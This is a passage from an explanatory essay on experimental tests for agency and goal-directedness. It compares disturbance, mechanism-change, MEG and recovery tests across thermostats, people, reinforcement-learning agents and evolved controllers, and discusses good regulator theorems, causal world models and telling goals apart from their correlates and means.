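The next table applies the tests to the room's thermostat and seven other systems. The frozen policy could be a network that was trained to balance a pole and no longer changes its weights. The network that adapts from context also has fixed weights, but its behavior depends on what happened earlier in the same session. The last system is a perverse thermostat with the rule h = 9(T − 20), which heats a room that is too warm and cools one that is too cold.

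Kenton and colleagues give the verdicts under the mechanism-change test for the rock, the thermostat with and without its designer, the frozen policy and people. The other entries are deductions from the definitions, not published results.

| System | Disturbance test | Mechanism-change test | MEG | Recovery from perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Fails: it has no sensor, and nothing about it varies to oppose a push | Fails: it would be no bigger in a wider pipe | Zero if the rock has no alternatives, maximum if its size counts as a choice | Fails: if someone pulls it out, it stays out |
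| Ball in a bowl | Fails: there is no sensor to block | Fails: it rolls downhill in a bowl of any shape | Maximum if the direction it rolls counts as a choice | Passes |
| Thermostat | Passes | Fails: its rule stays the same | Maximum in the on/off version | Passes, unless the heater reverses |
| Thermostat with its designer | Passes | Passes if the designer learns of the change | Maximum in the on/off version | Passes, even after a reversal, once the designer has changed the rule |
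| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Depends on the task: a good pole-balancer passes | Fails: its training is over | Usually high where it trained | Usually passes near the conditions it trained in |
| Network that adapts from context | Depends on the task | Passes if its context covers earlier rounds and it learns from them | High if it is competent | Can pass, even after a reversal |
| Person | Passes for whatever the person is controlling | Passes | High if the experimenter guesses the goal | Passes |
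| Perverse thermostat | Fails: disturbances grow | Fails: its rule stays the same | Maximum, or minus the maximum in the signed version | Fails for 20 degrees, but may settle at an extreme |

The tests agree best about people, whom Kenton and colleagues call perhaps the most typical example of an agent.

The rock example shows that MEG has the same problem Kenton and colleagues found in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. If we model the rock as choosing between two sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, its actual size is the single best choice and it scores log 2. The formula doesn't rule out treating a rock's size as a choice. The ball also scores log 2 in a model where it starts on the left or right of the bowl equally often and can roll either way. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a choice before calculating MEG, just as someone using the mechanism-change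 test has to decide what counts as a policy.

Most of the disagreements arise because the disturbance test requires a sensor and the mechanism-change test requires a rule that can change, while the measures of recovery require neither. MEG and the mechanism-change test don't require the system to push a variable towards a value rather than away from it. A version of the perverse thermostat that could learn to keep driving the temperature away from a value after its heater reversed would pass the mechanism-change test.

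The disturbance test does depend on direction. With a loop gain of −9, the temperature in the perverse thermostat's room runs away, just as it does with the reversed heater, because only the product of the heater's effect and the thermostat's gain matters to the temperature. A milder version with a loop gain of −0.5 settles, but one degree of colder weather makes its room two degrees colder. Powers's stability factor is negative for a controlled variable, but here it is 1 − √(2/4), or about +0.3.

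Some systems that seem to drive a variable away from a value are controlling another variable. Someone backing away from a growling dog increases the distance between them, but usually stops once it is large enough. If the dog steps forward, the person steps back. The distance changes less than it would if the person stood still, so the distance passes step 4 of the disturbance test. The perverse thermostat has no such distance to maintain and stops only where its machine reaches a limit.

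### Is the difference only one of timescale?

The thermostat passes the disturbance test and fails the mechanism-change test, but perhaps this depends only on how long we take a single occasion to be. The argument goes like this:

1. A disturbance that lasts long enough is a change of mechanism.
2. The thermostat's average output over a long enough period is its policy for that period.
3. This average changes when the mechanism changes.
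4. It changes because of the output's effect on the temperature.

If all four premises were true, the thermostat would be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition without any help from its designer.

The first premise is correct if we choose a suitable length for the rounds, since a change of mechanism applies in every round. If each round lasts an hour, this room has time to settle within a round. A cold winter lasts thousands of hours, so it counts as a change in the mechanism that determines the temperature. A disturbance that began and ended within an hour would not count as one.

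For the second premise, we can leave out the earlier rounds, as Kenton and colleagues do for the slot-machine algorithm. In the room, the heat in one minute depends on the temperature a minute earlier, which depends on the heater and the weather. If we leave out the earlier minutes, the heater and the weather directly influence the level of heat. Once the room has settled, that level is

h = G(r − d)/(1 + kG).

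It changes with the weather (d) and the heater (k), so the third premise is true as well.

Calling an average a policy seems defensible, even though the average doesn't record what the thermostat would have done at other temperatures. Kenton and colleagues allow that the level of detail in a model may affect whether it contains any agents. In one of their examples, somebody designs a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if it leaves out correctness instead. They think each answer is reasonable for the question its model is used to answer.

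Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem about combined decisions does not rule out the average either. It covers only simplified models that keep all the information about the decision's inputs, and averaging discards that information.

The fourth premise is false. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat's output still responds to the weather, which violates the second condition for a terminal edge. With k = 0 the output is 9(20 − d), ignoring any limit on the machine, so a fall in the outdoor temperature from 10 degrees to 0 raises the output from 90 units to 180. With the heater connected, the same fall raises the output by only 9 units, because the heater's warming reduces the shortfall.

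A person with a dead radiator would also turn the dial up at first, but would eventually give up. We could make the thermostat do something similar by adding a fault detector that switches it off whenever its output has no effect. Its output would still respond to the weather when the heater worked, but would be zero in any weather once someone disconnected the heater. On the timescale of hours, it would meet both conditions for a terminal edge, so by the letter of the definition it would be an agent, although it would be only slightly more sophisticated than before.

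The two conditions also don't require the response to be a good one. With the reversed heater, the thermostat's average output changes from 9 units to its maximum, which is a change in the wrong direction. Kenton and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that agents always choose the best policy, but an experimenter can't assume this. It seems best to check both that the response stops when the output has no effect and that it changes direction when the effect reverses. The plain thermostat fails both checks, and with the fault detector it would pass only one.

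The tests coincide for some systems. A system passes both if it can find out how its output now affects the variable and adjust its rule to keep the variable where it was, and if the change lasts long enough for it to do so. A longer timescale is not enough for a system that has no way of finding this out.

For a network that adapts from context, the verdict can still depend on the timescale. The network has a single fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions. If that rule is its policy, the policy is fixed, like the weights. If we instead divide the session into rounds and treat the way it acts in each round as its policy, the policy can change, because what the network learns in earlier rounds can affect how it acts in later ones. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the verdict then depends on how long the rounds are and how quickly the network learns.

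### Reversing a person's controls

Reversal is a particularly useful change because a fixed rule can often compensate for a weaker actuator but not for one that works backwards. *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) describes an experiment that Marken and Powers published in 1989. People used a mouse to keep a cursor lined up with a moving target. Every so often the computer reversed the connection, so that moving the mouse to the right sent the cursor to the left. The cursor didn't jump when this happened, so the only sign of the change was that the person's corrections had the wrong effect.

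Marken compared the person with a simulated controller with a fixed rule. Immediately after the reversal, both pushed the cursor away from the target. The larger the error, the faster they moved the mouse, so the error grew exponentially. After about half a second, the person's movements abruptly diverged from the simulation's. The person brought the cursor back to the target, while the simulation's error went off the graph.

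Visitors to Marken's website can try a version called *Levels of Control*. They read in the instructions that the mouse will reverse, but it is still almost impossible to avoid the runaway. People usually overshoot a little in the opposite direction when they recover. They may also need time to learn to regain control, so the half-second recovery is probably a practised skill.

For half a second, then, a person behaves like the thermostat with a reversed heater. An experimenter who stopped recording at that point would have no evidence of a change in policy, but another second of recording would provide it.

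Marken's explanation is that people have at least two control systems, one inside the other. A fast one controls the distance between the cursor and the target. A slower one controls the relationship between the mouse and the cursor or, as the website describes it, the quality of the fast system's control. When that quality drops, the slower system changes the direction of the fast one's response to errors. If this is right, the mechanism-change test is a disturbance test of the slower system, with the reversal as the disturbance and the quality of control as the controlled variable.

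The results fit this explanation, but they don't complete the disturbance test for the slower system. Completing it would require finding out how people sense the quality of their control and blocking that sense, perhaps by hiding the cursor just after the reversal. The simulation rules out only a controller with a fixed rule and no memory. A single, more complicated rule that included "if the error keeps growing, change direction" would produce the same movements, and people who have met several reversals may well have learned a rule like that. They could then be changing their policy at a reversal or following one that already allowed for it, and the same question arises for a network that adapts from context.

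Marken also describes a simpler demonstration by Powers, Clark and McFarland from 1960, in which a person holds one arm out straight while the experimenter presses lightly on the hand. The person has to drop the arm as quickly as possible when the experimenter gives a short downward push. Although the push is in the right direction, the person always pushes up briefly first and can't suppress this. Muscle recordings showed that this was an active response, not just elasticity. Someone who tested only the first moments would conclude that the person was trying to keep the arm up, while a slightly longer test would show that the person was trying to lower it.

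### Reversing the controls of learning programs

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with five learning programs. Each had to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right 50 times a second. A trial ended when the pole tipped by more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The programs had to last an average of 195 steps, or nearly four seconds, per trial over 100 consecutive trials. The researchers then reversed the two pushes, trained the programs again, and restored the original controls.

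Four of the programs used reinforcement learning. The Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each of a limited number of situations, and the double deep Q-network does this with neural networks. The policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the probability of each action, and the actor-critic learner combines both approaches. The fifth program, OpenNARS for Applications, is a reasoning system that learns rules from experience.

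All five did far worse immediately after the reversal. They were still learning, but at that moment each was using the policy it had learned with the original controls. The drop is a good indication of how a frozen policy would have performed indefinitely.

In the simplest condition, the researchers reversed the controls as soon as a program reached the target. In another, they added an input that showed whether the controls were currently reversed.

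| Learner | Learning after the reversals | With an input showing the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Reached the target faster in each new phase | Didn't reach the target |
| Double deep Q-network | Reached the target faster in each new phase | Improved |
| Policy gradient | Took longer than in its original training | Didn't reach the target |
| Actor-critic | Took longer than in its original training | Improved |
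| OpenNARS for Applications | Did about as well with the restored controls as at the start | Improved |

The paper's abstract gives a bleaker account, reporting that most learners didn't return to their original performance while the controls were reversed, and that only OpenNARS retained what it had learned when the controls returned to normal. The Q-learner and double deep Q-network could have reached the target sooner even if they performed very badly just after each switch, but Eberding and colleagues don't reconcile the two accounts. The results for individual learners are therefore less certain than the large drop they all shared.

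Eberding and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner and double deep Q-network adapted better because they never stop trying random actions. A program that only refines its current policy has to unlearn that policy before it can adapt. They also say the Q-learner may have benefited from its simplified description of the cart and pole, because they had chosen how to group the possible positions and speeds. They didn't adjust any program's settings for the reversal, so some of the difference between programs may be due to settings that suited the original task.

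A third condition tested only the actor-critic learner. The researchers trained it for 250 trials with normal controls, then for 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 trials with reversed controls, and then for another 250 trials with normal controls. The longer it had trained with reversed controls, the worse it did when they returned to normal. The task in the last phase was always the same, so the differences came from what the program had to unlearn.

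Eberding and colleagues point out that the reversed task is just as hard as the original, so a program that noticed the change and discarded everything it had learned should need about as long as it did the first time. A program that noticed how similar the tasks were could do much better by keeping what it had learned and swapping left and right, which is roughly what Marken thinks people do with the mouse. The policy-gradient and actor-critic learners did worse than they should have done by starting again.

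All five programs can still count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition if we include the learning process. The definition would then put a person who recovers in half a second in the same category as a program that needs hundreds of trials. Recovery time is a better guide than a yes or no to what a system will do after its controls reverse.

### Frozen and evolving populations

The experiment that comes closest to comparing a thermostat with and without its designer is a simulation in *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026). It evolved simple controllers for a simulated bacterium that moves around a dish containing food. Each controller is a list of 20 numbers that converts sensor readings into movements. It operates the bacterium's body for a limited time, which runs down 20 times more slowly near the food. When the time runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller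 takes over the same body. The controllers receive no reward, but those that stay near the food last longer and leave more copies.

Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages at once and repeated the experiment three times. The unselected controllers at the start spent about 3% of their time near the food. After evolution, the populations spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time there. A constant push that used no sensors could achieve at most 40.5%.

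Halfway through some of the runs, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the signal for the food's direction. He stopped evolution in some populations and let it continue in others. The frozen populations steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, which was worse than the unselected controllers. The evolving populations first collapsed in the same way, but in all three runs they recovered to more than 40.5%. Over the same period, the typical weight the controllers gave the food signal changed sign.

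No single controller learned anything, so testing one would give the same result as testing a thermostat. The population and the body together did adapt, and Shkolnikov attributes agency only to this combined process. This supports Kenton and colleagues' claim that whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. In this case, an experimenter can switch that process off.

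Including a creation process doesn't guarantee that a system will pass, because the process may be unable to produce the right change. In the populations that recovered, mutation size could evolve. Shkolnikov also tried two fixed sizes. With one, the populations stayed near zero in all three runs, and with the other they reached 44%, 53% and 5%. Three runs are too few to compare these methods precisely, as he says, but they show that continued evolution sometimes fails to help.

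Kenton and colleagues' short definition describes a change in how a system's actions affect the world. Swapping the sensor signal instead changed what the controller observed, while the bacterium's movements had the same effects as before. The swap still reverses the feedback loop, as a reversed heater does, and changes the best policy in the same way. Another of Shkolnikov's changes moved the food to a different source and left the controller's senses and movements alone. Evolving populations then spent 80%, 54% and 72% of their time near the food, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for frozen ones.

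When Shkolnikov changed the strength of the bacterium's motor or the size of the food, the existing controllers often kept working without adaptation, like the thermostat with a weaker heater. An experimenter who tried only these changes could not have told the frozen populations from the evolving ones.

An earlier version of the simulation produced something closer to the rock in the pipe. Shkolnikov had added a separate guidance system that pulled the bacterium roughly towards the food, and he expected evolution to produce controllers that used their sensors to steer the rest of the way. Instead, it produced a nearly constant backward push, which slowed the bacterium so much that its heading stopped changing and it settled just inside the feeding area. A push that used no sensors worked equally well, so blocking the evolved controller's sensors should make no difference, and the controller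 would fail the disturbance test. The population had still evolved, without any instructions, a push that kept the body near the food.

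## What passing each test implies about a model inside the system

The nearly constant push in Shkolnikov's simulation kept a bacterium close to its food without carrying any information about where the food was. Other systems might need a good deal of information about their surroundings to do as well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to prove that regulators in general need it, and concluded that a brain can regulate successfully only by forming models of its environment. If results like this hold, an experimenter who sees a system pass a test learns something about what is inside it, and can compare tests by how much information about its surroundings a system needs to pass them.

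### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator responds to the state of some system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to the same state in the same way.

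To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state. It could make the outcomes more uniform by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that has reached the minimum therefore always produces the same outcome from a given state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but it could do just as well by sticking to one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, with one action for each state, a model of the system.

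The name "model" sometimes fits. The heating system that reads only an outdoor thermometer has the rule h = 20 − d, so anyone who knew its output could work out the weather. But if the system heats a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, leaving the heater off is a perfect rule. That rule also gives one action for each state, so it counts as a model of the weather even though its output is the same in all weather.

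Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the standard objection to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. The theorem shows only that some optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, and that function may be trivial. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

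Low entropy also doesn't mean that the regulator produces an outcome anyone wants. When the outdoor temperature was 10 degrees, the room with the reversed heater always ended up at −8, so its final temperature had the lowest possible entropy.

### Integral control and the internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that if a linear controller completely removes the effect of a class of disturbances, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must sense the controlled variable and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The same applies to a moving reference value. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the principle informally in terms of the signals that a controller has to track.

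*Integral control* is the simplest example of such a copy. The thermostat we have been using leaves the room a degree too cold. An integral thermostat removes this error by using the shortfall to adjust its previous output:

new h = old h + g(r − T).

In this example, g = 0.5 and the room settles within each hour. It is 10 degrees outside, and the heater's 10 units keep the room at 20. If the outdoor temperature drops to 0, the room falls to 10 degrees. The thermostat then adds 5, 2.5, 1.25 units and so on, and the room warms to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 degrees and eventually returns to 20.

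Each hour multiplies the error by 1 − gk, where k is the heater's effect. The error shrinks toward zero whenever gk is between 0 and 2, so with g = 0.5, any k between 0 and 4 works. With the weaker heater, the error still shrinks toward zero, but by a quarter each hour instead of a half. With the reversed heater, it grows by half each hour. So the designer needs to know only the sign of the heater's effect and a rough upper limit on its size.

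Once the room is back at 20 degrees, there is no shortfall, but the thermostat still has to produce 20 units of heat. It can do so because it stores its last output and repeats it. Constant weather follows the same rule, with each hour the same as the last, and the thermostat's model of the weather is just a copy of that rule.

The copy a thermostat needs depends on the pattern of the weather. If the outdoor temperature falls by a degree every hour, the integral thermostat lags behind and the room stays two degrees too cold. To remove this error, the thermostat also has to store how fast to raise its output. For a daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights, it needs a part that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours. The textbook chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* gives an example in which a controller has to follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance.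 By the same reasoning, that controller needs both an oscillator and a part that stores its last output.

The condition about small changes in the parameters is essential. The system with the outdoor thermometer keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees in any weather, without sensing the room or remembering anything. But if its heater loses a tenth of its power, the room's temperature becomes

T = 0.9(20 − d) + d = 18 + 0.1d,

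which is exactly what the ordinary thermostat achieves with a full-strength heater. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) builds this condition into the definition of the problem, by requiring the error to die out despite both disturbances and changes in the system under control.

The disturbance test doesn't require perfect control. An ordinary thermostat passes it without any memory, so passing doesn't show that a system contains a copy of whatever generates the disturbances. An experimenter could infer that the system contains such a copy only from a stricter test, in which the error disappeared completely and still disappeared after a small change to the heater.

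### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of a model that covers these agents too. An observer first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of states that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

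For each state of the agent, the observer can list the states of the environment that go with it in this collection and treat the list as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. After the agent acts and senses something, its new belief includes every possibility that its old belief and the new evidence leave open. It may also include others, because the definition allows agents to forget.

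For example, suppose an observer of the integral thermostat counts any room temperature from 19 to 21 degrees as success. In constant weather the error halves every hour, so a room that starts in this range stays in it. When the output is 10 units, the outdoor temperatures compatible with success run from 9 to 11 degrees, and this range is the thermostat's belief. If the room then measures 19.5 degrees, it must be 9.5 degrees outside. The thermostat raises its output to 10.25 units, and its belief becomes 8.75 to 10.75 degrees, which still includes the actual 9.5 degrees. An observer who counted 18 to 22 degrees as success would attribute a less precise belief to the same thermostat.

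Even a doorstop has a model by this definition. It has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

The good regulator theorem implies that every good regulator has a model, but it leaves open whether the regulator uses that model. The sensing step of the disturbance test can help answer that question. If a system regulates just as well with its sensors blocked, it doesn't need beliefs that respond to evidence.

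### Adapting to every change in the environment

Richens and Everitt ask what a system must know to adapt when its environment changes. Their agent observes some variables and then makes a single decision, aiming for high expected utility. The decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that the utility depends on, so the setup covers tasks like predicting the weather but not tasks like heating a room.

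The theorem covers a very large class of changes. A *local intervention* replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value alone. It might set a lamp to "off", add two degrees to a temperature or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture picks between such interventions with given probabilities. The agent has to cope with every mixture on any variable, including those it can't observe. It knows which change has occurred before choosing its policy, but it can't retrain.

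An agent's *regret* is the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is at most δ after every change, somebody who knows the agent's utility function and all its policies can work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. It is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links.

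The theorem applies only if no single decision is best in all circumstances. It also has exceptions, but only where numbers match exactly, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility without changing its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

For example, suppose a machine puts cheese on the left with probability 0.7 when a lamp is off and 0.1 when it is on. These numbers come from a similar example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A mouse can't see the lamp or the cheese, but it goes where cheese is more likely. The experimenter doesn't know either probability and can only watch which way the mouse goes.

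The experimenter turns the lamp off with probability m and otherwise puts the cheese on the right. If the mouse knows this, it should go left when 0.7m is more than 1/2, that is, when m is above 5/7 (about 0.71). The experimenter tries many values of m to find where the mouse switches, then divides 1/2 by that value to get 0.7, the probability that the cheese is on the left when the lamp is off. With the lamp on, the mouse would normally go right, so the experimenter turns the lamp on with probability m and otherwise puts the cheese on the left. The mouse now switches at m = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.1 that the cheese is on the left when the lamp is on. The two probabilities differ, so the lamp must affect the cheese.

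The same trick works for whatever controls the lamp, and for the causes of that. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the result this way, working backwards from the utility one layer of causes at a time.

If the mouse isn't perfect, it may switch at the wrong point. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1. The mouse might then switch anywhere between about 0.64 and 0.79, and the experimenter's estimate of the probability could be anything from 0.64 to 0.78.

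### Pursuing many goals in one environment

An agent may also have to know a lot if its goals vary while the environment stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can see the complete state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

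Richens and colleagues show how to estimate the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, using only the agent's choices. They offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. On the icy floor from the earlier example, one could ask a robot to make 100 moves and either slip at most m times or slip more than m times. Each option would require a different first action, so the robot's first action would reveal its choice. If it slips a quarter of the time, a competent robot will prefer the first option once m reaches 25.

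The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.75, the probability that a move on the ice succeeds, this gives the following limits.

| Largest number of sub-goals (n) | Error when δ = 0.1 | Error when δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Agents that can handle long goals must therefore have accurate information about the environment even if they often fail, but they may still know very little about rare events. If P is 0.001, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error could be nearly five times P.

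Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer useful limits on any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

They also tried a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) assumes uneven ability and bounds the error for each transition separately, using the agent's performance on goals specific to that transition.

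Both of Richens's theorems concern what someone could work out from a policy. They don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that any part of it looks like one.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent that knows how its actions change both a room's temperature and the reading on a thermometer can plan for any goal involving the two. But if somebody holds a match to the thermometer, the agent also needs to know that the room's temperature affects the reading and not the other way round.

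### Does adapting demand more than resisting disturbances?

The ordinary thermostat and Richens and Everitt's agent meet very different standards, so comparing them doesn't show that the mechanism-change test is stronger than the disturbance test. The thermostat passes the disturbance test by partly controlling one variable, which takes little more than the right sign for its corrections. Richens and Everitt's agent needs an entire causal model because it must perform near-perfectly after every change in an enormous class, whereas the mechanism-change test can involve just one change.

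Coping with one change may take very little knowledge. Suppose the integral thermostat reverses the direction of its corrections whenever the error has grown since the previous hour. When the heater reverses, the room drops from 20 degrees to 0. The thermostat then changes direction, and the room warms to 10, 15 and 17.5 degrees and eventually returns to 20, provided the machine can run in reverse. In a cold spell the thermostat changes direction by mistake, but the error has grown again an hour later, so it changes back. It also recovers when the heater weakens, so it can cope with all three of the changes we began with. It has to store only its last output, its last error and a direction.

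To remove the effect of a daily temperature cycle completely, the system would also need to contain an oscillator with the right period. So what the system must contain depends on which disturbances and changes the experimenter chooses, and on how well the system has to perform.

They also depend on whether the system can learn after the change. Suppose a mouse on the icy floor counts how often each direction has led to cheese, and occasionally tries the less successful one. Given enough rounds, it will find the better direction after any change to the ice or the cheese that makes one direction better. But it stores only two success rates, so it can't tell whether the ice or the cheese has changed. Richens and Everitt's theorem still applies to agents that collect new data after each change, but the causal information may then come from the new data rather than from what the agent knew before.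 The people and programs in the reversal experiments could learn from their mistakes in this way, so their recovery doesn't show that they had a causal model beforehand.

Richens and Everitt's theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect any part of the environment that matters to the utility, but the mechanism-change test often alters how a system's actions affect its environment. They expect that the theorem can be extended. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents that do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses its tools. In their earlier workshop paper, though, the algorithm for recovering the causal model must be given the direct effects of the agent's actions. For the heated room, it would need the value of k, which changes when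 the heater weakens or reverses.

It is therefore reasonable to infer a causal model from successful adaptation when the changes are many and varied, and the system does nearly as well as possible after each one before it can learn from the results. A few successes are much weaker evidence. Suppose the experimenter with the lamp tries only m = 0.6 and m = 0.8, and the mouse correctly goes right the first time and left the second. Even if we assume that the mouse always makes the best choice, the probability of cheese on the left with the lamp off could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.83. Without that assumption, the mouse might have memorised a response to each arrangement.

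## Telling the goal from its correlates and its means

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to explain why an AI assistant needs to know why she chose them. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

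An experimenter who tests for agency may likewise know that a system has a goal without knowing which variable the goal concerns. The system may be pursuing something that usually correlates with the variable the experimenter has in mind, or it may be pursuing that variable only as a means to something else.

### Disturbing one variable at a time

The disturbance test can separate two correlated variables if some disturbance would move one and not the other. A lamp beside the thermostat's sensor can help test whether the thermostat controls the temperature of the room or only the temperature at the sensor. Cold weather can't separate the two, because it lowers both. Suppose the lamp would warm the sensor by two degrees and have no noticeable effect on the rest of the room. The thermostat's rule becomes h = 9(20 − (T + 2)), where T is still the room's temperature. Solving this together with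 T = h + 10 gives a room temperature of 17.2 degrees and a sensor temperature of 19.2.

If the heater's output stayed fixed, the lamp would warm the sensor from 19 degrees to 21 and leave the room at 19. Instead, the sensor warms by only 0.2 degrees and the room cools by 1.8. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, even when this makes the room colder.

Marken's disk demonstration on MindReadings works the same way. Visitors control the size of a disk well until the computer also changes the size of the six disks around it.

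Distraction could also have made control worse, but it wouldn't explain why the disk grew when the ones around it grew and shrank when they shrank. We would expect this from someone who was controlling the disk's relative size, as Marken concludes, but he doesn't report how steady any measure of relative size was. To finish the test, someone would have to calculate the stability of several candidates, such as the ratio of the diameters and the difference between them, and keep the one best protected from disturbances.

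Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs towards some cheese wants that particular piece or any cheese, whether cream cheese would do, and whether the mouse just wants to stop being hungry. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. An experimenter can tell two candidate goals apart by finding a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece. But there are always more candidates to try, and the experiment can't rule out those that nobody has thought of.

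### A maze with two kinds of floor

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, separated two correlated candidates in a simulated T-shaped maze. The maze had a reward pill at the end of one of its two arms and a floor of either grass or sand. They trained two neural networks by reinforcement learning. Agent A saw only mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B saw all four combinations of floor and pill position.

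The researchers first watched both agents in the two kinds of maze that agent A knew. They then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor, and also changed the floor independently of the pill. They estimated the following probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| Condition | Response | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, observed | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, observed | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
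| Pill placed on the left | Goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill placed on the right | Goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to the "left" type | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to the "right" type | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's results pair grass with going left, while its description of the training pairs sand with a pill on the left. One of them probably has the labels the wrong way round.)

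Both agents look equally good at finding the pill until the researchers move it. Agent A then goes left 53.6% of the time when the pill is on the left and 52.7% when it is on the right, so the pill's position makes almost no difference. Agent A still nearly always follows the floor, and each type of floor comes up about half the time. Agent B follows the pill and ignores the floor.

This experiment is closest to the disturbance test. If an agent took the same route after the pill was moved to the other arm, it would end up in the wrong place. Agent B changes its route, which cancels the disturbance, but agent A doesn't. The researchers didn't block the agents' view of the pill, which would have completed the test, but they ruled out the main alternative by changing the floor separately.

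This is not a mechanism-change test, even though the researchers intervened and behaviour changed. Both agents had frozen policies. The researchers changed where the pill was on a particular occasion, and the agents could see its position, but turning left still took them left. Agent B followed the same rule throughout. If the researchers had reversed its controls, it might have walked away from the pill every time.

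We can also use the results to estimate how MEG would change in a different environment. If we treat each run as a single choice between the two arms, with getting the pill as the utility, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives agent A a score of about 0.64 in the original mazes and agent B about 0.67. Once the pill's position no longer depends on the floor, agent A's score drops to almost zero and agent B's stays the same.

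The maze can't show whether agent B's goal is the pill or the reward it brings, because the pill always brought a reward. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to make the pill worthless and give agent B a chance to learn that, because with a frozen policy it would have kept collecting pills.

### Side effects, means and ends

The floor and the pill are easy to change separately because neither causes the other. A means is harder to separate from its end because the system uses the means to achieve the end.

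The disturbance test can sometimes distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose a tenant adjusts the thermostat to stay comfortable, and damp air makes the room feel three degrees colder. The tenant turns the thermostat up. The room's temperature rises while the tenant's comfort hardly changes, so the temperature was only a means to comfort. This works because something other than temperature can affect the tenant's comfort. If nothing else could, no disturbance could distinguish the two.

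The causal approach is to change the link between means and end. Kenton and colleagues do this by cutting a variable off from its effects to check for a terminal edge. This showed that the mouse on the ice cared about the cheese and not about its own position.

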